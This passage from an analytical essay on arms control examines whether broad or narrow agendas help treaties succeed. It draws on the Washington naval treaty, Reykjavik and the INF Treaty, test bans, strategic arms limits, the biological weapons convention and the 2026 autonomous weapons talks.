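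The American government explained its refusal in a paper dated 4 November. It argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials had also expressed a fear in 2023 that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it.

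The argument about flexibility is weaker than it looks, because a weapons protocol could let its members tighten binding limits without ratifying them again, as the Montreal Protocol does. Verification is a harder problem, since a state cannot easily tell whether a rival's drone has a human operator or only appears to. A government that complied could therefore lose an advantage to one that cheated. It would give up less under a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid them.

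Russia has long maintained that existing law is sufficient. In Geneva it also objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled. The governments reached agreement only after talking through the last night.

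The governments told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the governments avoided the word "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. In 2028 the experts must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

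The gap between 163 votes in New York and this result in Geneva is partly due to voting rules, since the First Committee decides by majority. The New York vote also included at least 35 states outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties. A non-binding resolution commits a government to little, and some states that voted yes may not want a strict treaty. The count of around 100 at the conference is therefore a better guide to support for binding rules, and it is still a large majority of the CCW's members.

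### Whether the mandate is a step or a delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The mandate's wording gives her some support. The experts had to work on "possible measures" in 2022 and on "elements" from 2024, and now they have to write the instrument itself. The United States and Russia also did not block a description of the weapons, which many people doubted the experts would ever get.

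If she is right, we should see specific prohibitions return in the 2027 drafts, at least for weapons that behave unpredictably. We should also see the United States or Russia start bargaining over a protocol's content, for instance by seeking exceptions for missile defence. In 2028 we should see the experts recommend a binding protocol and the members agree to adopt it or set a date for finishing it.

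Critics such as Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". If the mandate is mainly a delay, the experts will spend 2027 restating existing law in greater detail. In their 2028 report, they will then list several possible legal forms without choosing one, or recommend a voluntary document, and the members will extend the talks towards the Eighth Review Conference in 2031. The American plan already ran to that date.

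A binding protocol that only repeated existing law would formally fit either reading, but it would be shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use. A voluntary document that clearly banned unpredictable weapons might change armies' behavior more. Whether specific prohibitions return is therefore a better test than the document's legal form, and the March and August 2027 sessions should give the first evidence.

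The critics are more likely to be right. The United States, Russia and Israel also opposed negotiations in 2021, and each can still block the result. The experts have 20 days of meetings over two years, and the seven states wanted more than that for 2027 alone. The comparison with Vienna in 1985 is also discouraging. Governments there postponed the rules too, but they had already agreed that the next text would be a protocol, whereas in Geneva they left open the question that had divided them for years.

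Even so, the work may be useful to countries that decide to leave. They could take the agreed description and the elements to the General Assembly, or start their own talks, modeled on Ottawa and Oslo. The Assembly took a similar route in 2013, when it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Rauf expects the choice to depend on what the experts achieve by 2028 and whether the majority is willing to move.

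Leaving to negotiate a separate treaty would probably achieve less on autonomous weapons than it did on landmines. Clearing minefields makes a country's own land safer whatever Russia or the United States does, but a country that gives up autonomous weapons may have to fight an enemy that keeps them. The governments developing the most advanced systems are also among those least likely to join. A separate treaty could still restrain its members and their suppliers, but supporters would have to show that this was worth more than a weaker rule the major powers might accept.

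## Whether adding issues helps or blocks a deal

The experts on autonomous weapons had only one subject to settle and still could not agree on specific bans, so a short agenda does not guarantee a treaty. Adding an issue may win over a reluctant government by offering it something it wants, or it may give a government that was ready to sign a reason to refuse.

Suppose a treaty has ten items, each with a 90 percent chance of acceptance. If the chances are independent and one refusal defeats the whole treaty, all ten pass with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Ten separate treaties on the same items would produce nine agreements on average. To give the package a 90 percent chance, negotiators would need each item to be about 99 percent likely to pass. If they can instead drop one refused item and sign the other nine, the chance of a treaty rises from 35 to 74 percent.

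Multiplying the items' chances makes no sense, however, when governments trade one item for another, because each item's chance of acceptance then depends on what else is in the treaty. Neither the factory inspections nor the bomber withdrawal had any chance alone, but X and Y both accepted them together.

Relations between governments also make the items pass or fail together. Suppose relations are good half the time, when every item is certain to pass, and bad the other half, when each has an 80 percent chance. Each item still passes 90 percent of the time, but all ten now pass 55 percent of the time. In the extreme case, every item passes when relations are good, which is 90 percent of the time, and none passes when they are bad. A package of ten is then as likely to pass as a single item. Some critics of arms control think reality is close to this extreme, and if they are right, there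 is little point in arguing about how many issues to include.

### The Washington Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were still in an expensive race to build battleships. The encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) notes that the American and Japanese navies each saw the other as its most likely enemy. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 by proposing a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The three powers would scrap those under construction and fix their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6.

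*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the Foreign Relations of the United States series, contains the limits that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted in the Five-Power Treaty (the Washington Naval Treaty).

| Limit on total tonnage | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
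| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | None | None | None | None | None |

Japanese planners believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners made much the same calculation, so they wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent. The difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Neither side would move, and Hughes cabled his ambassador in Tokyo that asking for a higher ratio was "virtually a rejection of the entire proposal" (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). If the delegates had discussed only the ratio, there might have been no figure both sides would accept.

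Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent in return for a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa and several other island groups. A fleet fights less well far from its dockyards, so keeping American bases away from Japan partly made up for Japan having fewer battleships. The negotiators exempted Hawaii and applied the ban to British islands only east of 110 degrees longitude, which left Britain free to build a base at Singapore.

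Newspapers at the time disagreed about whether this was a trade. On 2 December the Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* listed limits on fortifications among the guarantees Japan might want before accepting the ratio. A cable from Washington on 14 December, in Papers Past's *Disarmament*, called Japan's acceptance "unconditional", though it came with a plea to keep the new battleship *Mutsu*. A trade is more likely. According to Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, American officials who later reviewed the conference minutes traced the fortification clause to a talk between Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, on 1 December, before Japan accepted the ratio.

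Japan kept the *Mutsu*. In compensation, the United States could finish two more battleships if it scrapped two old ones, and Britain could build two new ones if it scrapped four.

Two more treaties dealt with the political disputes behind the naval race. In the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis. The treaty also ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, which American officials feared might draw Britain into a war on Japan's side. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the countries with interests in China promised to respect its territory and seek no new exclusive rights there. Japan separately agreed to give back Shandong, the Chinese territory it had captured from Germany in 1914.

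The United States got naval equality with Britain, a clear lead over Japan and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance. In return, it gave up a building programme that could have made its navy the largest in the world, as well as the chance to fortify its islands near Japan. Britain gave up its alliance with Japan and its long-standing lead at sea, but avoided an arms race in which, 1914-1918-online suggests, it could only have come third. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for safer home waters and lower spending. Italy won equality with France in capital ships, which satisfied Italy more than France. China got Shandong back, along with promises that no country was obliged to enforce.

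Naval officers in both countries complained. Kato had to overrule protests from his own staff. An American critic argued in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) that Japan had won "an unprecedented naval victory" and that the quarrel over the ratio had hidden Japan's real aim. We would expect complaints from both navies if each side had given up something valuable.

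The delegates also reached agreement by leaving issues out. Hughes had wanted limits on smaller warships in proportion to the battleships, but by November he was willing to discuss them separately. France then asked for more submarines than Britain would tolerate, and Britain wanted plenty of cruisers to protect its trade routes. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the cruiser race followed. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers and other small warships but failed, mainly because the British and Americans could not agree. If Hughes had insisted on limiting cruiser numbers in 1922, he would probably have lost the battleship limits too.

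Using separate texts helped in the US Senate, which approved the Five-Power Treaty by 74 votes to 1 but the Four-Power Treaty by only 67 to 27, four more than it needed. Senators who disliked the Pacific pact could still vote for the naval limits. The governments still kept the two treaties connected. The UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921) gives 17 August 1923 as the date the Four-Power Treaty took effect. The five naval powers deposited their ratifications in Washington the same day.

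As the naval treaty neared its end in the 1930s, Britain proposed renewing only the treaty's ban on fortifications, and Pell recorded American officials meeting to discuss a reply. The ban lapsed with the rest of the treaty at the end of 1936. The United States had accepted the ban in return for a naval ratio that Japan no longer observed, so it had little reason to renew it.

### From Reykjavik to the treaty of 1987

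An added issue made the ratio acceptable in Washington, but another blocked a deal at Reykjavik in October 1986. Over two days, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev made all of this conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. The United States would have had to confine its testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the two leaders signed nothing.

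Linking missile defence to strategic weapons made military sense. A defence that can stop 1,000 warheads is nearly useless against 10,000 but could be decisive against 1,500, so a country that cuts its missiles has more to fear from its rival's defences. The same reasoning hardly applied to intermediate-range missiles. Soviet missiles of this type aimed at Europe could not reach the continental United States, so an American defence there would not have changed their value much. In Haas's terms, missile defence had a substantive link to strategic weapons but mainly a tactical one to intermediate-range missiles.

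Gorbachev had been willing to treat the intermediate-range missiles separately earlier in 1986. On 28 February 1987 he returned to that position and offered a treaty on them without any condition about missile defence. The condition had not changed Reagan's position, and it kept American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, where they could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, had argued at a Moscow forum that month for untying the package, because he thought a space-based defence would not work.

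Once they had dropped missile defence, the negotiators added other weapons to the deal. NATO governments worried that the Soviet Union would replace the banned missiles with ones of slightly shorter range, and in April Gorbachev offered to abolish those as well. In July he gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Asia, which also made inspection simpler. In August Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, promised to scrap his country's 72 older Pershing missiles, to which the Soviet Union had objected. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, covered more types of missile, in more places, than they had discussed at Reykjavik.

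The INF Treaty, often cited as a victory for narrow negotiation, does show how much linking a deal to the wrong issue can hinder it. But the added issues mattered too, because they dealt with substitutes for the missiles that the treaty would ban. An agreement on strategic weapons took longer. The Soviet government kept its condition about missile defence until September 1989, and it signed START I with the United States in July 1991.

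### The Conference on Disarmament

Governments have tried to halt the production of fissile material for weapons both as part of a package and as a separate treaty. In August 1957 the United States, Britain, France and Canada expanded Stassen's offer, which linked a production halt to a test halt, into a larger package whose measures could not be accepted separately. The Soviet government rejected the package, and the London disarmament talks collapsed. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, uses declassified documents to describe how American officials then began to separate its measures. In March 1958 Philip Farley of the State Department proposed separating a pause in testing from the production halt, and the production halt from the rest of the package.

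By the end of 1958 all three nuclear powers had stopped testing, but they were still making fissile material. President Eisenhower liked the proposed production halt partly because it would preserve the American lead, and the Soviet Union refused it for the same reason. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet diplomat, asked why his country should accept when the United States had been producing for five years longer. Separating the two measures allowed only the test halt, which both sides already wanted, to go ahead.

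The British government needed an extra inducement because it worried that a halt would leave it without enough material for its own bombs. It told the Americans it could accept a properly verified halt if they supplied the material it lacked. In July 1958 the two countries signed an agreement that led to an exchange of weapons designs and material.

The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, took up the subject decades later. In 1996 it finished negotiating the test ban, although India blocked the treaty's adoption there and Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly. A ban on producing fissile material seemed the natural next treaty. A committee met for a few weeks in August 1998, but the Conference did not renew it the following year because members disagreed about which other subjects to take up at the same time.

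| Subject | Who pressed for it | Main resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to fissile material production | Western states | Pakistan; for some years, states that wanted other subjects treated alongside it |
| Arms race in outer space | China and Russia | United States |
| Promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Non-aligned states | Western nuclear powers |
| Nuclear disarmament | Non-aligned states | Most nuclear powers |

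The United States was ready to negotiate on fissile material but not on space weapons, and China would not start one negotiation without the other. China softened its position in 2003. A year later the American government announced that it no longer thought a production halt could be verified, and in 2006 it submitted a draft treaty with no inspections. The draft needed ratification only by the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to enter into force, according to Burr, so Pakistan could not have delayed it by refusing to ratify. But as a member of the Conference, Pakistan could still block the negotiation.

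On 29 May 2009 the members finally adopted a programme of work that provided for negotiations on fissile material and discussions on the other three subjects. The supporters of those three subjects got less than they wanted, but each could report some progress at home. Pakistan joined the consensus, then held up the decisions on chairs and meeting times that the working groups needed to begin. A programme lasts for only one year's session, so this one expired unused, and in 2010 Pakistan refused to accept a similar one.

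Pakistan objected to the production halt itself. Heinrich explains in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* that Pakistan wants a treaty to cover existing stocks because it believes that halting only new production would leave India with a permanent advantage. Dropping space weapons from the agenda would not address that concern. Adding existing stocks might satisfy Pakistan, but it would give India and several other nuclear powers a reason to refuse. Winning Pakistan's consent might also reveal other opponents. Burr notes that some analysts suspected China of "hiding behind" Pakistan.

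A consensus rule makes agreement difficult in a large body, even on a single item. The Conference has 65 members. If each were 99 percent likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only 52 percent of the time. In practice members often follow their allies, which improves the odds, but the Conference has to reach consensus again every year. It set up subsidiary bodies to discuss its subjects in 2018, 2022 and 2024, but as of 2026 it had not produced a treaty since it finished work on the test ban in 1996.

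The Conference is therefore weaker evidence against broad packages than its reputation suggests. Links between subjects explain much of the delay before 2009. Since then, a strong objection to one subject and a rule that lets any member block decisions have probably mattered more.

### Whether political relations decide the outcome

The strategist Colin Gray would have thought most of this irrelevant, because he argued that governments accept serious limits on their arms only when they are friendly enough not to need them. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank critical of arms control, quotes his conclusion that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant". She also cites the diplomat George Kennan, who described armaments as mainly a symptom of bad relations, and she credits the INF Treaty to the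 change in relations under Gorbachev. Dodge concludes that the United States should not hurry into another agreement, but her explanation of past treaties could be right even if that advice is wrong.

Political antagonism explains some failures that the breadth of the agenda cannot. From 1981 to 1983, American and Soviet negotiators discussed intermediate-range missiles in separate talks, with no condition about missile defence, and reached no agreement. The agenda was narrow, though less simple than in 1987 because the Soviet side also wanted to count British and French missiles. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington naval treaty, whose terms had not changed since 1922. In the meantime, Japan had invaded Manchuria, and officers who had always disliked the treaty had gained influence. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* finds that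 the deeper the antagonism, the less likely the naval conferences of the period were to succeed.

Relations are less helpful in explaining why talks succeed at one moment and fail at another. Reagan and Gorbachev were both in power in October 1986 and in February 1987, and relations had not obviously improved in between. Their governments had even expelled or withdrawn large numbers of each other's embassy staff later that October. In February Gorbachev removed one condition, and the two leaders signed a treaty within ten months. The comparison is imperfect, because the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and the Democrats, who were likely to spend less on missile defence, had won control of the Senate. Gorbachev may have dropped the condition partly because he had less to fear.

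The nuclear powers also stopped testing in November 1958, the month Khrushchev began a new crisis over Berlin. The Soviet government accepted a pause in testing but still refused to halt fissile production, although both had been part of the package it rejected in 1957. If relations decided everything, it would have refused both again. In Geneva in 1927, Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers although neither seriously expected to fight the other. Their dispute soured relations for a while, so a failed negotiation can cause bad relations as well as result from them.

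Gray's claim is also hard to test as he put it, because anyone can call a treaty between rivals unimportant after they sign it. The American and Japanese navies were planning for war against each other in 1922 when their governments agreed to scrap battleships and leave islands unfortified. Those limits look serious. Gray's supporters could answer that the two governments were on better terms than their admirals, or that the limits failed when they were most needed. They may be right, but they could say something similar about almost any agreement.

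A fair test would set a standard of importance in advance, perhaps the measure of depth that Downs and colleagues use. It would also rate relations using evidence from before the talks ended, such as military alerts and expulsions of diplomats, so that signing the agreement could not itself count as proof of good relations.

Comparing many negotiations would raise the same doubt as Poast's alliance data, because governments may add issues when they already expect to agree. They may also add inducements to rescue failing talks, which would make broad agendas look harmful. The best evidence would come from talks in which the agenda changed while relations stayed much the same, along with private records of what each government would have accepted before and after the change.

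The evidence so far suggests that relations between governments limit which measures they will consider and how long they keep their promises. Within those limits, the choice of issues can decide whether they reach a deal. The evidence for this effect is stronger for the 1987 INF Treaty than for the Conference on Disarmament, where hostility between India and Pakistan may be enough to explain the deadlock since 2009.

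Pakistan could eventually provide a test of Gray's explanation. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rules, and Pakistan has complained ever since that it did not get the same treatment. If Pakistan made peace with India and then accepted a production halt on the terms it now rejects, Gray's explanation would look stronger. If it accepted those terms in return for a similar exemption, while relations with India were still hostile, that would be good evidence that adding an issue can produce agreement between hostile states.

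## Whether partial agreements lead to larger ones

Negotiators who save a deal by leaving an issue out usually say they will return to it. Hughes left cruiser numbers out of the Washington naval treaty, and three of its signatories limited them eight years later. Other gaps have stayed open for decades, and people who study arms control disagree about whether signing a partial treaty helps close them.

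Optimists expect a partial treaty to build trust, institutions and habit. Officials get used to exchanging data and settling complaints, each government sees the other keep its word, and the next negotiators start with definitions that both sides already accept. Pessimists expect the treaty to relieve the pressure that brought governments to the table. Voters think someone has dealt with the problem, generals ask for new weapons in return for their support, and governments shift their competition to whatever the treaty left out.

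If the optimists are right, the next treaty should follow fairly soon and reuse the institutions and procedures of the first. Protest should fade after the signing if the pessimists are right, while money and effort shift to weapons the treaty does not restrict. A single treaty can have both effects, so it matters how large each one is.

Suppose a partial treaty delivers 30 percent of the benefit of a full one. Without it, governments have a 5 percent chance each year of agreeing on the full treaty, so they wait 20 years on average and lose 20 years of full benefit. If the partial treaty lowers the yearly chance to 4 percent, the average wait grows to 25 years, but governments lose only 70 percent of the benefit each year, or the equivalent of 17.5 full years. If it lowers the chance to 3 percent, the wait is about 33 years and the loss about 23. On these simple assumptions, the partial treaty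 is worth signing if it cuts the yearly chance of a full treaty proportionally by less than the share of the full benefit it delivers.

### Nuclear tests

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air from far away, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake using a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted international control posts, and inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet government said the inspectors would spy.

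The pause in testing that accompanied the talks did not build lasting trust. In April 1962, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Fifteenth Meeting* (1962), the American negotiator Arthur Dean complained that his government had relied on Khrushchev's promise not to resume first and had dismantled large parts of its testing areas. After the Soviet Union resumed, the Americans needed more than half a year to prepare for tests in the atmosphere. Dean refused to accept another pause without controls. He conceded that no system could catch every violation, but he wanted one that made discovery likely enough to deter a rational government.

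By early 1963 the dispute over a full nuclear test ban was largely about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government thought it could accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work, so a compromise of five might not have produced a treaty. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, for which they most needed inspectors.

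Supporters of the treaty won over doubters partly by promising more underground testing. Cameron notes that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate the ban could increase American nuclear superiority because the United States was better at testing underground. He privately told West Germany's chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces. The American military chiefs wanted an active underground testing programme in return for their support, and got it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

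The two superpowers had carried out about 570 tests by the end of 1963, and nearly 1,200 more before they stopped in the early 1990s. Their average rose from about 30 tests a year to about 40. The treaty looks more effective if 1964, when they carried out fewer than 60 tests, is compared with 1962, a record year with about 175. But the weapons laboratories clearly found a substitute for testing in the air.

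The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, although France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Antinuclear protest movements in the United States and Britain shrank after 1963, as pessimists who think partial agreements reduce pressure for larger ones would expect. Relief after the Cuban missile crisis may explain some of the decline, and the Vietnam War soon gave campaigners another cause.

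In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the three governments said they would keep negotiating to end all tests. The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, came in 1974. It limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which left room to develop most of the warheads either side wanted. The treaty stalled in the Senate under Reagan amid arguments about Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

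Governments finally negotiated a full ban between 1994 and 1996, when the two largest testers had already stopped. The last Soviet test was in October 1990 (Comănescu 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*), and the last American one was in September 1992. Optimists can point to the technical preparation that Daley describes, in which the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that the 1996 treaty adopted. Those methods made a ban easier to write once governments wanted one, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to make them want it.

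### Why the comprehensive test ban is not in force

The 44 states that must ratify the 1996 treaty are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. Several nuclear powers insisted that all 44 ratify to make sure that India, Pakistan and Israel joined.

In July 2026 the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed it.

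Some of the nine justify their position by citing another's. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests or detect every violation. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, has argued that China would probably ratify if the United States did. Even if all three ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea could still keep the treaty out of force.

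States have tested nuclear weapons on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. The CTBTO credits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with creating a norm against testing. But the large nuclear powers had mostly stopped testing before they signed, and they already had plenty of data from earlier tests, so the treaty may have helped to preserve a pause that had already begun.

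Although the treaty has not taken effect, it has also produced an institution. More than 90 percent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Черненко in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and still sends their data to Vienna. In 2026 about 250 experts rehearsed an on-site inspection in Namibia, but no government can request a real one until the treaty is in force.

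This gap has become more important since October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests, and that officials left it unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, and both deny it.

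The accusation revives a problem from the early test ban talks. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a much weaker seismic signal. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports an American experiment to help detect such tests. Inspectors could help settle such cases, but the governments accusing each other are among those keeping the inspection system from taking effect.

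### Strategic arms

The SALT I freeze on missile launchers did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. In 1970, American and Soviet negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads. The United States, which had already tested them, proposed a ban with inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union, which was behind in developing them, proposed a ban on production and deployment that would have left it free to test.

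With no limit on warheads, the United States could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with a Minuteman III, which carried three. Refitting 550 silos this way added 1,100 warheads but no launchers. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that carried up to ten warheads each.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, SALT I | About 5,700 | About 2,500 | American estimates |
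| 1979, SALT II | About 9,200 | About 5,000 | American estimates |
| 1990, before START I | 10,563 | 10,271 | START I rules |
| 2001, START I cuts complete | 5,949 | 5,518 | START I rules |
| 2018, New START limits take effect | 1,350 | 1,444 | New START rules |

The table shows strategic warheads. The counting rules differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the combined total rose about two and a half times between SALT I and 1990.

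SALT I probably did not cause most of that growth. The United States had begun installing multiple warheads two years earlier, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and continued even after the ABM Treaty weakened that reason for doing so. Cameron argues that American presidents kept improving their forces to persuade skeptics at home and reassure allies abroad, so winning support for arms control partly required new weapons. He also cites Schelling's 1985 complaint that negotiators had argued about numbers while neglecting the race in accuracy, speed and warheads.

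The agreement obliged both governments to continue negotiating and was to last only five years. The United States also warned that it might leave the ABM Treaty if they did not reach a fuller agreement in that time. They had not done so when the term ended in 1977, but both said they would keep observing the freeze, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty. SALT II, signed in 1979, did cap the number of warheads per missile. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

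START I was the first of these treaties to require large cuts in strategic weapons, limiting each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It reused parts of earlier agreements, including the 1972 rule against interfering with the other side's satellites and the on-site inspections of the INF Treaty, which supports the optimists' view that partial agreements lead to larger ones. But in a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank, the former American defence official Eric Edelman gives much of the credit to the fall of the Soviet Union, arguing that agreements became relatively easy to reach once the ideological rivalry had gone.

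The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, and New START of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550. The New START reduction was smaller than it looks, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Edelman blames the end of the cuts on worsening relations, Russian violations of other treaties, new nuclear states and China's growing forces.

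New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in about half a century. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits while they negotiated. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China wants much larger American and Russian cuts first, because it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each. The American government gave up the chance to extend the limits it already had because it was holding out for a broader agreement.

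Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on arms cuts. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026) considers the meeting a real first step because China took part, and suggests judging it partly by whether negotiators are named at the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The Arms Control Association is less hopeful, noting that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

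The cuts have so far outlasted the treaties. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) cites an expert report that put the world total at about 12,200 warheads at the end of 2026, including about 2,450 awaiting dismantlement. But the experts thought arsenal growth was likely or possible in every nuclear state except Israel.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it let states make and store them. In 1968 the British government proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale and still kept stocks of it, so they were unlikely to give it up without strict inspection. They had much less experience with biological weapons and less confidence in them. Britain also thought nobody could reliably verify a biological ban with the technology of the time, so waiting for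 a complete verification system could delay a treaty indefinitely.

The Soviet Union and its allies objected that separating biological from chemical weapons would weaken the case against chemical weapons, and in 1969 they proposed a treaty covering both. That November President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. His advisers saw little military use for the weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet government accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

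The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. Its members may not develop, make or store biological weapons and must destroy any they have. But the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty clearly banned this work, so it was a violation rather than a shift to weapons the treaty allowed. The case also weakens the claim that a first treaty builds trust. Other governments did not know enough to punish the Soviet Union, and when Russia admitted the violation in 1992, they learned that two decades of apparent compliance had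 been very weak evidence of actual compliance.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. Their talks began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, and partly to the technology, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

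The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to continue negotiating "in good faith" on chemical weapons, but it sets no deadline. The provision was meant to answer the objection that a separate treaty on biological weapons would lead governments to neglect chemical ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological convention. In the meantime, Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year pause.

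The long delay in banning chemical weapons is consistent with the Soviet warning, but a joint treaty might have taken just as long. Disagreement about inspecting chemical plants was the main obstacle to a chemical ban both before and after 1972. If governments had kept the two bans together, they would probably have spent those years without a biological ban as well. However, separating them led to a biological treaty without inspections, and its members have since failed to add any.

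### Iran

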